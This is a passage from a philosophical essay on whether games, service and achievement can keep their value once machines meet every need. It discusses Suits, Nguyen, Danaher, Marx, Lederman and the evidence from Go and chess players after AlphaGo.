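Ridge's view is awkward for Utopia. Fitness and mental sharpness can support the value of a game today, but Suits's Utopians already have perfect health, so their games would have to rely on fun, beauty and the like. Suits's own later account of play creates a worse problem. According to Ridge, Suits came to think that playing means diverting resources from instrumental activities. Utopians have no instrumental activities, so they could not play at all. Ridge finds this highly counterintuitive, and it is a good reason to prefer his simpler definition of play as an unscripted activity that people do for fun.

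Gingerich (2018), in *Freedom and the Value of Games*, accepts that difficulty matters but thinks Hurka's account is too narrow, because games also let people feel free. Nobody has to play them, and many of them leave the next move open. Someone who knows the best move in every position at draughts has little of this freedom, while someone deciding how to draw a word in Pictionary has plenty. Games also end, so players can see how their decisions turned out, which is rare in projects such as saving Venice from the sea. But for Gingerich, part of feeling free is the sense that an activity is leisure rather than work, and people who had never had to work might not feel this as strongly.

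### Striving without needing to win

C. Thi Nguyen gives a reason for playing that requires neither a needed result nor a victory. *Competition as Cooperation* defines striving play as taking on unnecessary goals and obstacles because one values the activity, or the experience of it, for itself. People usually choose a means because they want the end, but striving players adopt an end because they want to go through the means. Nguyen calls such ends disposable. A basketball player, for example, tries hard to score for an hour and then stops caring about the score.

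The definition excludes people who play only to win. They can never fully cooperate, because every win for one side is a loss for the other. Two striving players can, because a defender who blocks a shot frustrates her opponent's attempt to score but gives the opponent the struggle she came for. This works only if the players are well matched and enjoy the same kind of contest. Nguyen admits that he would be treating his wife badly if he got her to play Diplomacy, a game of lies and betrayal, knowing that she would hate it. The abstract of Michael Ridge's keynote describes an extreme case, "stupid games" (Twister seems to be one), in which failing is the fun part, but only if people try in earnest to succeed.

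Striving play fits Utopia because its value does not depend on anyone needing the result. It also explains why the carpenter might be content with a crooked house. But it makes the value of the process depend heavily on how the struggle feels or what the player gets out of it. Nguyen's later work especially emphasizes aesthetic experience, such as a climber's sense of moving gracefully through a hard sequence of holds.

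Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, doubts that beauty explains enough. Weightlifting and distance running are difficult but have little beauty. Nguyen also values the harmony that people feel when a challenge takes everything they have. Hurka points out that a novice on an easy climb can feel as stretched as an expert on a hard one, so if this feeling were the point, the novice would have no reason to improve. In *Defending Games*, Nguyen answers that achievement alone cannot explain all the ways people play, and that aesthetic value matters at least as much. They could both be right, since neither denies that achievement and beauty have value.

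Professional golfers relish the pressure of being in contention late in a major tournament. Hurka also thinks most people can feel that kind of pressure only when something outside the game, such as money or a career, depends on the result. Utopians would have neither at stake. They could still play for reputation, but staying calm under pressure would be a rarer achievement than it is now.

### Danaher's case for withdrawing into games

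Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, treats something like Suits's Utopia as a goal for policy. He thinks paid employment is structurally bad, even for people who like their jobs, because it exposes workers to arbitrary power and takes over their time and attention. So he welcomes automation. But he sees that machines capable of ending employment would probably also take over science and the relief of suffering, from which people draw much of their sense of purpose. He proposes that people leave such tasks to the machines and devote themselves to family, friends and games.

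Danaher adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must be trivial and its players must know that it is. Winning may build skill or character, but it improves the world only by accident. Without this condition, religion might count as a game, even though believers take it entirely seriously, and so might a pointless office job, even though the employee needs the wage.

One of Danaher's arguments is that a furniture maker who lives by selling tables may have to sacrifice quality for speed, while one who doesn't need to sell can concentrate on doing the work well. This is convincing about commercial pressure, but a craft also gets its standards from the needs of users, since a good table is one that people can sit and eat at. Danaher's argument supports freeing makers from the market, which Morris wanted, but not freeing them from users, which Morris did not want.

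He also borrows from Hannah Arendt, who ranked labour for survival below making durable things, and both below action, in which people start something new in front of others. Players can invent moves and whole games before an audience, so a life of games would leave room for action. Danaher puts little weight on this argument because it depends on accepting Arendt's ranking. He adds that idleness can make people freer, since people who don't need wages or an employer's approval are harder to manipulate.

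He responds to the objection that such a life would be lesser partly by arguing that people may have a duty to accept it. For example, if self-driving cars are safer, people have no right to endanger others by insisting on driving. This shows that people should sometimes let machines take over, but not that games would make up for what they had given up.

Some of the games might take place in virtual worlds, and Danaher argues in *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life* that a virtual life can be meaningful. Nozick's experience machine is a weaker objection to this than it may seem, because people in the machine have false beliefs about where they are and achieve nothing, while people in a virtual game can know that it is virtual, make their own decisions and form real friendships with the other players.

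### Happiness without meaning

Some philosophers who write about meaning in life reply that games would be an inadequate substitute for work. They distinguish a meaningful life from a happy one, and hold that meaning comes from serving something of value, for instance by helping people in need, discovering truths or creating beauty. Danaher's games cannot provide this, because he has defined them as trivial. They might make people cheerful and skilful without replacing the achievements they used to have at work. Danaher is open to this objection by his own standards, since he has said elsewhere that meaningful achievements must produce something of objective value. Good intentions would not make the games meaningful either, because nobody can sensibly intend to do good through an activity she knows is trivial.

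These critics illustrate the point with Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock up a hill for ever. Suppose the gods had promised that the rock would stay at the top after a million attempts. Sisyphus would then have a reachable goal and a formidable obstacle, yet his labour would seem hardly more meaningful than before. The example is less damaging than it looks, because Sisyphus is still serving a sentence. He lacks the lusory attitude, so he is not playing a game. A volunteer who trained for years to push a boulder up a mountain would be more like a mountaineer, whom many people admire.

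The objection to triviality does not depend on Sisyphus, however, and it is largely right about solitary games. It is less convincing about games that people play together. Nguyen's basketball players give each other a good contest, which they both want, and Utopians would still need opponents and teammates after they stopped needing bakers. Machines could serve as opponents, often better ones, but they could not supply a game against an old friend. Providing such a game would be a real contribution, though a much smaller one than curing the sick.

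A related argument is that people become attached to particular activities over time. A nurse replaced by a machine might find plenty of other things worth doing and still never regain what nursing had meant to her. If so, a life of games might be good enough for people who had grown up with it but a poor replacement for work for those who had not.

### Making things scarce again

The Grasshopper has a similar worry at the end of Suits's book. He foresees that Utopians will come to think their lives are "scarcely worth living" if they are "merely games". They will persuade themselves, and then others, that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, and finally they will pass laws against the computers. After a while, carpentry and science will seem vitally necessary, and games will again fill the time between them. This also makes sense of his dream, since these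 people would be playing games without knowing it.

The Grasshopper calls their belief about houses a delusion. But once the law has taken away the computers, people without houses need carpenters, and Hurka's missing good comes back. The shortage is artificial, because the Utopians could end it by repealing the law, but people's need for houses is real while it lasts.

Suits took a darker view of the problem in *Return of the Grasshopper*, a sequel published in full only after his death in 2007. He thinks humanity must always alternate between privation, when goods are scarce, and boredom, when they are plentiful. In his view, abundance would not last because people would find it unbearable. Two late chapters are titled "Lusory Luddites" and "The Scarcity Machine", which suggest a society that breaks its machines or manufactures shortages to have something to do.

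Christopher Yorke, who studied Suits's unpublished papers, doubts that anyone can know this much about Utopia. If its games were like chess and golf, they might not hold people's interest through a lifetime of leisure. If they were entirely different, nobody today could judge whether a life spent on them would be ideal. Yorke therefore uses Suits's vision only as a guide to designing better games now. His scepticism seems somewhat overdone, since people with a free weekend and enough to eat already know a little about choosing difficulty for its own sake. But a weekend is poor evidence about a lifetime, and this limitation weakens both Suits's confidence in games and his later gloom about boredom equally.

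Artificial scarcity also differs from a game in that it binds people who did not choose it. A golfer who refuses to carry the ball to the hole restricts only herself, and she can stop playing whenever she likes. A ban on house-building computers applies to everyone, including people who dislike carpentry and only want somewhere to live. Like the farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot get a machine, they would not be playing a game.

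## A free cancer cure: work that exists to meet a need

Hardly anyone would support banning a cure for cancer so that researchers could be useful again, though some people might support a ban on house-building computers for the sake of carpenters. In 2008 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined someone who has worked on a cure for twenty years, gaining knowledge, skill, friends and allies. An alien superintelligence then offers her a finished cure for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky thinks she should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun she could have solving the problem herself.

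He is surely right, but the case is awkward for anyone who values work for its own sake. The researcher's obstacles were necessary, so she was not playing one of Suits's games. If she loved the work because patients needed the result, its process value depended on its product value. Whoever meets that need ends both, and she had spent twenty years trying to meet it herself.

### Goals to satisfy and goals to pursue

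Yudkowsky separates goals that are good to satisfy from goals that are good to pursue. Curing cancer is good to satisfy because people want to live in a world without cancer, and how they get there matters far less. Once cancer is cured, though, they have nothing more to do towards that goal. He concludes that a civilisation meant to last also needs goals whose value lies in an ongoing process.

The researcher should take the cure because of what patients would go through while waiting for her to find it herself. Their experience in the meantime is part of the history, and the value of the end state, V(s_T), leaves it out. V(s_T) is the same whether the cure arrives today or in ten years, as long as the world ends up the same. Suppose patients lose 1,000 units of value for each year of delay, while a year of research has a process value of 5 for her. If she turned down the offer and found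 the cure ten years later, she would gain 50 and they would lose 10,000. The numbers are invented, but no plausible ones would reverse the result.

Yudkowsky thinks some activities matter for more than their results. In a running race, for example, it matters that the other runners are real and that the runner could lose. It also matters that the runner uses their own legs instead of pressing a button marked "Win", and that they consciously experience the race, which an unconscious program simulating it would not.

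The researcher cannot recover all of this by refusing the cure. She would still make an effort, but her eventual discovery would give patients only what they could have had for thirty dollars. They would depend on her only because she had turned the offer down.

People who keep their jobs could also lose some of the meaning they find in work. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who value both making something useful and knowing that the output depends on them. In the model, a machine that could credibly replace them weakens the second source of meaning, even if the firm keeps them on. If wages adjust fully, the firm has to pay them more to compensate for this loss, and if wages adjust only partly, workers bear some of it. A developer may even profit from demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it, because the demonstration lowers the value of the human alternative.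 The model shows how this loss could arise but doesn't estimate how many workers would feel it.

### Caring about patients and caring about helping them

A doctor who says she wants to save lives may want the lives to be saved, or she may want to be the one who saves them. A machine that saves more lives would satisfy only the first wish. *Does meaning require authorship?*, a blog post about the future of human purpose, lists saving lives among the goals of people who want to be a cause and not just to enjoy results.

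Jens Jørund Tyssedal builds his argument in *Good Work* on this difference. He starts from a problem that Marx scholars have long discussed: people's needs determine what work has to be done, so most of it isn't what anyone would freely choose to do. Concern for others does not solve the problem, because someone who cares only about her patients wants them to recover but has no reason to want the work of treating them. To want the work, she must also value her own part in helping them, which Tyssedal calls "caring about caring". But he criticizes valuing one's contribution without caring about the people who benefit as "contribution-fetishism".

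Tyssedal thinks that hardly anyone would want a whole job without valuing its contribution, since most other goods are easier to find elsewhere. A person who wants to develop a talent for abstract thought might become a professor of mathematics, but she would develop it better without assignments to mark or committees to attend. People who work for money or recognition want those things rather than the work. Valuing the contribution can be enough to make a fairly good job something a person is glad to have in her life.

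Tyssedal's boldest example is a society where technology has left everyone with about two hours of dull factory work a day. Jan Kandiyali, whose reading of Marx is close to his, thinks that work must also develop a person's own powers to be fully satisfying. Tyssedal replies that people might prefer their two hours of drudgery to the Garden of Eden, because it lets them do something for one another. This is plausible as long as somebody has to do the work. If a machine could do it, the workers would be like the researcher who refuses the cure, and their work would seem largely ceremonial because nobody would need them to do it.

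Tyssedal recognizes that work can have this kind of value only while there are needs to meet. The more needs are met without work, the fewer chances people have to help, and he suspects that life would then be richer in private pleasures but perhaps poorer in value. He is reassured because he thinks it unrealistic to expect automation to remove all work, but that reassurance depends on his forecast being right.

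Whether the researcher loses anything depends on what she wanted. She might have wanted there to be cancer patients for her to cure, a monstrous wish that would give her reason to regret every cure but her own. More likely, she wanted to help cure people if they had cancer. The alien's offer removes the occasion for this wish without frustrating it, much as a good meal removes the wish for food, and it is hard to see what she has lost. But she might also have wanted her life to include being useful to people, whatever they needed. That wish would be frustrated only if people stopped needing anything from her, and after one cure she can still move on to another disease.

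### Marx on producing for one another

Karl Marx gave a reason to think that people could not live well without being useful to one another. In *Comments on James Mill, Éléments D'économie Politique*, notes written in 1844 and first published in full in 1932, he asks the reader to suppose that "we had carried out production as human beings". A maker would express her individuality in an object and enjoy seeing it there. When someone else used it, she would enjoy knowing that she had met a human need. The user would see her as completing something in his own nature, and she would find herself confirmed in his thought and love. Each would do the same for the other, and their products would be like mirrors in which they saw their essential nature.

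Marx contrasts this with production for exchange, in which a baker makes bread to get something else. Her customer's need for the bread doesn't motivate her, but it makes him dependent on her and gives her power over him. If he asked for a loaf with nothing to offer in return, he would feel humiliated and she would think him impudent or mad. So on Marx's account, need is not good for people in itself and can just as easily degrade them.

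This makes Marx's notes harder to use against automation. If he is right about markets, most jobs today lack the relationship he describes, so automating them would remove only the chance of it. But he exaggerates. A baker can want her customers' money and still be pleased that they eat well, and many of her customers know she is pleased.

Part of what Marx describes would survive in a world where machines supplied everything. A potter could still express herself in a bowl, and a friend could still enjoy using it and think of her. But she could not complete her friend's nature, because the friend would lack nothing. In Jacobin's *For Karl Marx, Human Flourishing Is Inherently Social* (2025), Kandiyali holds that people fully flourish only in meeting the needs of others, and he rejects the common objection that Marx's good society depends on limitless abundance. If he is right, too much abundance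 would endanger that society, and nobody in a post-instrumental world could fully flourish, however much they loved their friends or their pottery.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, accept only part of this view. They argue that, given something like a basic income, people could get four of the five benefits of work they examine (income, excellence, community and meaningfulness) elsewhere, but not the fifth, social contribution. Cheering up a depressed friend with a round of golf is useful to him, but people outside one's own circle don't depend on it. Playing at building houses wouldn't count either, because anyone who needed a roof would get one from the robots. The conclusion follows partly from how they define work, as activity that meets other people's needs, but the point about the roof is hard to reject on any definition.

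They argue that contributing may matter less in such a world. People now depend on one another's labour, so it makes sense for them to base their self-respect on doing their share. If machines did nearly all the work, that reason would largely disappear. Objecting on behalf of future people would risk imposing on them the values of an age that needed workers. They also think the claim that a society run by robots would no longer be human begs the question, since human nature might have some other defining feature.

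This reply works well against anyone who values contribution for the standing it brings, but less well against the view that helping people is itself one of the good things in a life. If everyone became solitary, people might stop wanting friends, but they would still be missing out on friendship. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns would need to show that service, unlike friendship, loses its point when the circumstances that called for it end.

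### Lederman on service and grief

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman considers service, like friendship, good in itself, though he no longer believes this about being the first to discover something. He defines service as work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. He takes the idea that service is good from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the modern use of the word "robot". In the play, the manager of a robot factory promises a world without poverty or degrading labour, and his engineer objects that "There was something good in service". Lederman thinks everyone should agree with the engineer that the end of needed work would be a real loss.

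He disagrees with those he calls hardline pessimists, who think that nothing could make up for the loss of such work. He thinks that love of family and friends, new works of art, projects that people choose for themselves and the shaping of one's own character could together be worth more than the work. He adds that pessimists forget how bad most work is. In 2021 a former factory worker in Sichuan, who had quit because he could not find a job that left him time for himself, wrote a popular defence of "lying flat". That same year an American internet forum against work became famous for a worker's messages resigning from a job. These examples are weak evidence about service, because a man who leaves a factory that takes all his time may still value being useful to people.

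Lederman also makes a moral charge, asking what "stranger narcissism" there could be than regretting the end of other people's suffering because it deprives one of the chance to be a hero. The charge is fair against anyone who would rather the disease continued. It does not apply to a nurse who is delighted that her ward has closed but misses the work. It also does not easily apply to someone who worries about other people's lives, such as a grandmother who fears that her grandchildren will never be of use to anybody. Many needs, such as a town's need for a baker, also involve little or no suffering.

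Lederman uses Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live, to show how people can mourn something without wanting it back. Chestnuts once mattered so much there that one village has a "bread street" lined with chestnut trees, and the local dialects have separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried, or dried and then boiled with seasoning. The young no longer speak the dialects, and they drive up to the summer pastures too fast to name the places on the way. Older people grieve for this, but they do not want to go back fifty years, when they were less sure of a meal. Lederman expects to feel the same way about the end of needed work. In a comment below the essay, he explained that he wanted to show that many people dislike the idea of a post-work utopia out of personal grief, not because they have good reason to expect a worse world.

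The distinction is sound, and it should make people cautious about treating their own dread as evidence. But the gloomier judgement could still be true, since people also grieve for things whose loss has made the world worse. The comparison with the valley is also incomplete, because as chestnuts became less important as food and the young gave up the dialects, people still had other ways to be useful and another language to speak. A post-instrumental world would replace needed work with things of a different kind.

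Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, gives a social reason why even good replacements for work may fail. In a society that still treats a job as proof of respectability, someone who loses hers may see herself as a failure, however many hobbies are open to her. Scripter limits the argument to the period before a mature post-work society, so it supports Lederman's fears for his own generation more than the pessimist's view. Even if nothing can replace what is lost, the loss may still be worth bearing. Someone's life can go better after a friend's death than before it, even though new friends do not replace the one who died.

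### Welcoming every cure but the last

A pessimist can welcome the end of cancer, then of dementia, then of back-breaking labour, and still think that a life in which nobody relies on anybody would lack something. Suppose a society has a hundred needs, each of which makes life worse by 1, and that relying on one another makes it better by 30 as long as any need is left for people to meet. The total starts at −70 (−100 + 30), rises to 29 (−1 + 30) when machines have met ninety-nine of the needs, and falls to 0 when they meet the last one.

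| Needs left for people to meet | Burden | Value of relying on one another | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | 30 | −70 |
| 1 | −1 | 30 | 29 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The society was right to welcome each of the first ninety-nine machines, and even with no needs left it is better off than when it began. A hardline pessimist about this society would have to think that mutual reliance was worth more than all 100 burdens combined, while a more moderate pessimist need only think that it was worth more than the last one.

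She also has an answer to Lederman's list of compensations. He compares a world without needed work to the present one, in which work leaves many people little time for love or art. But people with only a little needed work would have nearly as much time for these things as people with none. The goods on his list therefore do a lot to justify the first ninety-nine machines but almost nothing to justify the hundredth. This is the best argument for Tyssedal's two hours in the factory.

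Her view faces two problems. First, friends would still rely on one another for company and affection, and families perhaps for small acts of care, so reliance might keep some of its value. She would have to hold, as Marx did, that being useful to strangers matters too. Second, she has to say which need should remain. It would have to be one that causes no hardship, such as the need for fresh bread, since it would be wrong to preserve anyone's cancer for this purpose. If machines could meet that need too, people would have to prevent them from doing so.

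### Making needs on purpose

The crudest way to bring back useful work would be to create harm for people to relieve, and this would defeat the value it was meant to restore. Scripter quotes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who points out that if jobs were the only thing of value, people should probably smoke more and create more mental illness, since both keep others employed. A firefighter who starts fires gets to rescue people, but they would have been better off without him. He also shows that he cares more about rescuing than about the people he rescues, which is contribution-fetishism at its worst.

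Giving people new wants is a subtler method. In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx complained that under private property every person "speculates on creating a new need in another" to make that person dependent. He objected to creating needs that benefit the supplier and harm the person who has them. New wants can also be good for the person who acquires them. A pupil whose teacher gets her to love Greek poetry will want books and conversation, and she is better off for it.

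Even a harmless new want would not give anyone useful work if a machine could satisfy it, as one might satisfy the pupil's wish for translations and someone to discuss them with. To create useful work, people would also have to forgo the machine. Tyssedal rejects as sinister a pill that would make workers want exactly the tasks society needs, and says it would be a surrender to necessity rather than a way of overcoming it. If some people restricted everyone's use of machines to create work, they would be doing the reverse, leaving the workers' wishes alone and adjusting everyone else's needs to suit them.

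The case is different when people agree to depend on each other. When two climbers share a rope, the one holding it meets an urgent need that exists only because they both chose to climb, and nobody thinks her care is a pretence. Two neighbours could likewise agree that one will bake for the other, who will mend her roof in return, both without machines. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns could fairly reply that this is still a game, since either neighbour could call a robot. But while the agreement lasts, a baker who oversleeps leaves her neighbour without breakfast. Such an agreement could restore some of what the philosopher G. A. Cohen called communal reciprocity, in which people value both serving and being served, but not the researcher's kind of service, because her patients never agreed to need her.

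## Go and chess after machines became stronger

Two people who play a board game also agree to depend on each other for an hour or two, even though machines now play chess and Go better than anyone. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players' behavior since then is unusually direct evidence of how people treat an activity once a machine surpasses them at it.

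### Lee Sedol's retirement

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 Lee, a South Korean, lost to AlphaGo by four games to one. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), DeepMind's account of the match, confirms that the program was AlphaGo, not the later AlphaZero, as some essays say. Janjevic (2016) reported in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* that just after the last game, Lee still thought the program was "at a level that can be challenged by humans".

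By November 2019 Lee had changed his mind. He retired that month at 36, after 24 years as a professional. He said that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated", and he attributed his single win to a bug in the program. CNN (2019) gave the rise of AI as his reason for leaving, but he had others. Futurism reported that his nationality kept him out of the Chinese and Japanese leagues, and that he had left the Korean league over how it handled money. In 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he said he had stopped because he could no longer enjoy playing. His retirement therefore does not show that losing to a machine is enough to end a career.

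Lee seems to have lost both his rank and a kind of discovery. Only one person at a time can be the best human or machine at Go, so few players could lose that rank to AlphaGo, but the loss of discovery could affect far more people. In a 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, quoted in a forum thread started by smatovic (2026), Lee said he had learned Go as an art, and that players who take their moves from "an answer key" are no longer practising one. Even a beginner may get less enjoyment from working out a move when her phone can show her the answer.

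### Chess and Go are still popular

Machines have been stronger than human chess players for almost thirty years, but this has not stopped the game from thriving. *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026) reports that Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million members. Many of these accounts may be dormant, but members played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day. Stronger machines did not cause the revival, which Averre attributes to the pandemic, smartphones and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*. Professionals once barely earned enough to live on, but ChessBase's *The new Prize Money ranking* (2026) reports that most of the top players are now millionaires.

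Go has kept its following too. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, wrote that the game became even more popular in Korea after his match, though he was writing for Google, which owns DeepMind.

In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, beat the program KataGo by two games to one. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed about the match in Lantz's *Go Lives*, explained that Shin began each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Another strong program wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who receive the same handicap. Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points, so he gave up only about seven points of his head start, although KataGo played less aggressively than it could have.

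The handicap made the result uncertain enough to be worth playing for, as rules do in any of Suits's games, though it also means this was not a human victory on equal terms. Two wealthy fans put up a cash prize and a car. After losing the first game, Shin Jinseo said he wished he had shown the fans something better.

### Whether players improved or only copied

Lee's worry about the answer key is partly testable. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each one, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate how often each choice would lead to a win. They then scored the human move by

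quality = 100 − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the human move),

with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the player scores 97.

The average quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to depart earlier from previously played sequences. Until then, the first move that made a game different from all earlier ones had scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and the others by about 0.60, which almost closed the gap. These gains are small for a single move, but they can add up over the thirty moves each player makes in the first sixty.

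About 40% of the human moves in the data matched KataGo's choice, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed those moves. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21, so players could hardly have memorised the best replies. The rise in novelty barely changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from programs playing each other to the records for the years before 2016, so that a move copied from such a game would no longer count as new.

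Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot fully explain the improvement, and their tests support this well. They cannot prove that AI caused it, because they only compare play before and after AI arrived. Their tests also do not show how the players felt about their moves. A professional who has absorbed a program's general approach may play a move the program would not have chosen and still feel, as Lee did, that the art has gone.

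Later reports disagree about players copying AI. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who replicate a program's moves instead of developing their own style, and reports that Shin Jinseo matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. The 2023 study found a 40% match rate across seven decades, most of them before AlphaGo existed, so strong players often chose the same moves as KataGo without having seen it play. The two figures may also cover different parts of the game.

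Morse thinks that top players now memorise fewer long opening sequences and rely more on general principles. He uses KataGo to test his own theories. He might guess that a variation will gain half a point, find that it loses three, and try to work out why. In his view, weaker players are more at risk because they too readily treat the program as an answer sheet, when Go is "an exploration with the other player". A commenter on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* also sees a social drawback, since players turn to programs to talk over their games even though programs are poorly suited to it.

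An amateur can keep the pleasure of discovery by leaving the chess or Go program off until after the game. A professional, like most employees, has less choice, because she would probably lose to rivals who had studied with the program.

### The achievement-gap argument

*Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) begins with Lee's retirement and argues that automation threatens ordinary workers with a similar loss. It adapts the philosopher Gwen Bradford's account of achievement. For Bradford, as for Hurka, an achievement must be difficult. The person must also bring it about competently, but its product need not be valuable. Winning the lottery is not an achievement, because the winner only bought a ticket and was lucky.

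Danaher and Nyholm judge achievements by four variables:

- the value of the output
- the person's causal contribution, which must not be mostly luck
- the cost of the person's commitment, in effort, time, attention or stress
- how voluntary the person's actions were

They weigh the four together, so high scores on some can outweigh a low score on another. A marathon run at gunpoint, for example, is still an achievement. Effort or sacrifice counts only if it is not arbitrary, so people cannot earn more credit by making a task needlessly hard.

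One of their examples is a taxi driver who starts working through an app such as Uber. The table shows how all four variables apply to her.

| Variable | Before the app | With the app |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the output | Passengers reach their destinations, thanks to her planning and driving | Passengers still arrive, but her own part of the service is worth less |
| Causal contribution | She finds passengers, chooses routes and drives | She drives |
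| Cost of commitment | She has to learn the city and where to find passengers | She has less to learn, but may work longer hours for a decent wage |
| Voluntariness | She needs the income | She still needs the income and may have fewer other jobs to choose from |

Danaher and Nyholm think automation tends to reduce the first three. The driver's longer hours do not make up for the loss, because they reflect low pay rather than greater achievement. Danaher and Nyholm say little about voluntariness, which is already limited for most workers.

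The driver has what Danaher and Nyholm call an order-following role, since she carries out the software's plan. If driverless cars took over and she repaired them, she would have a maintenance role, and they would compare her to a musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but less valuable than the performance. That comparison seems hasty, because finding a fault in a driverless car may be harder than driving a taxi, and the passengers depend on it just as much.

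She would keep the most if she supervised the fleet and designed its service. Danaher and Nyholm warn that few workers get such jobs, and that supervisors may not understand what a learning system does. AlphaGo's designers built a remarkable program, but they could not take credit for its particular moves.

Danaher and Nyholm sketch four responses. Employers could do more to provide the other goods of work, such as autonomy, skill and camaraderie, though these would be little comfort to someone who only staples paper. They could also keep some human work in the product, for example by having workers carve their own designs on machine-made furniture, as long as customers wanted it. Workers could take more pride in what their team achieves, provided each person's part was needed. Or people could look for achievement outside work. Danaher and Nyholm think this may be the ultimate solution, but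 fear that machines will create achievement gaps there too.

Their argument fits Lee poorly. AlphaGo outperformed him but did not take over his job. He could still choose to compete, and could win tournaments through his own skill and great effort. Danaher and Nyholm call his titles largely value-neutral, so the output had little value to lose. By their four variables, winning a title in 2019 was as great an achievement as winning one in 2015, so the loss he felt needs a different explanation.

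### Some gaps or an overall loss

Danaher and Nyholm present achievement gaps as the reverse of "responsibility gaps", in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. Tigard (2021), in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, agrees that automation threatens achievement and that their policy responses are needed, but denies that the problem is a gap in responsibility. This is mainly a dispute about classification, since the taxi driver has lost the same things either way.

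Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, raises a more serious problem by distinguishing the weak thesis that automation will remove some opportunities for achievement at work from the strong thesis that it will leave fewer of them overall. Danaher and Nyholm give good reasons to accept the weak thesis, but they do not show that automation will destroy more of these opportunities than it creates, which the strong thesis also requires.

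Scripter describes two ways automation might create opportunities for achievement. In "achievement spread", a machine takes over one part of a job, so more people can succeed at the whole. A country doctor with a good diagnostic program might save patients whom only a big-city specialist could have saved before. In an "achievement swap", a machine frees people for other demanding tasks. When cash machines began dispensing money, bank tellers spent more time advising customers. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had replaced laborious calculation with conceptual work that was also difficult but more enjoyable.

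One objection is that the country doctor achieves less with each patient because the program does the hard part. Scripter imagines a healer who cures any illness with a touch, which would be wonderful for her patients but no achievement, and replies that real doctors are different because the rest of their work remains difficult. This reply is sound as long as that work stays difficult, and Scripter defends it only for the near and middle term. Spread and swaps also depend on machines leaving some of the difficult work to people. Nobody has settled the empirical question of whether the strong thesis holds for today's economy. In a post-instrumental world, where no human effort is needed, something close to the thesis would have to be true.

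Scripter also thinks Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe some of their cases. One is an Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm. Choosing the route was never much of an achievement, and the work is still physically hard, so on Bradford's account doing it well may still count as an achievement. The worker has instead lost control over her own movements, which Scripter calls an "autonomy gap". The difference matters because a manager who thought the problem was a lack of achievement might offer a prize to the fastest picker and leave the surveillance in place. The taxi driver may likewise mind taking orders more than having less to be proud of.

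### Being outperformed and being unnecessary

Tasioulas, who denied that achievement was the main good in games, suggests in *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS* (2024) that it is the core good of work. Achievement here means meeting difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. Other goods depend on it, since part of the value of having colleagues is working with them towards such an end. A basic income could replace wages but not achievement. Keeping AI out of some jobs would not help much either, because workers who knew that a machine could do as well, far more efficiently, might be haunted by the pointlessness of their work. Tasioulas compares them to people in unnecessary government-created jobs in the Soviet Union.

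Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is less worried. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that an activity is not meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Chess supports his argument. Almost every chess player is worse than thousands of other people, and this was true long before computers became strong. If being outperformed made an activity pointless, hardly anyone would ever have had a reason to play.

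The same is true of jobs, up to a point. Less skilled surgeons still do useful work because the best surgeon cannot treat everyone. Suppose a city has 1,000 patients a year and its best surgeon can operate on 200. The other 800 need someone less skilled. If a machine were better than any surgeon and could operate on all 1,000, the human surgeons would have nobody left to treat unless some patients accepted a worse operation. A machine threatens the point of their work only when it is better than they are and can treat everyone who needs it. Amodei is right that being outperformed does not make work meaningless, but Tasioulas is worried about workers who are no longer needed.

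Stronger machines cannot make chess players unnecessary, because nobody needed the results of their games. A player can also refuse a machine's help, since the difficulty is part of why she plays. If a surgeon refused a better instrument for that reason, her patients would be worse off. The popularity of chess is therefore good evidence that people can go on valuing a process when a machine is better at it, but poor evidence about jobs that people value because others need the results.

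Professional players do supply something that people pay for, but their spectators want to watch human beings. Morse says that KataGo's games against itself are of an astonishingly high standard, yet the fans who paid for the match in July wanted to see what Shin Jinseo could do. Singers and athletes may have the same protection, and perhaps some teachers. Taxi drivers mostly do not, because their passengers want to reach a destination. Even in chess, very few of those 277 million members could make a living from being watched.

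Lee's complaint about the answer key may apply to more kinds of work than his loss of rank does. Researchers also want to find things out for themselves, and other people often need their findings.

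## Mathematics after AI began proving major theorems

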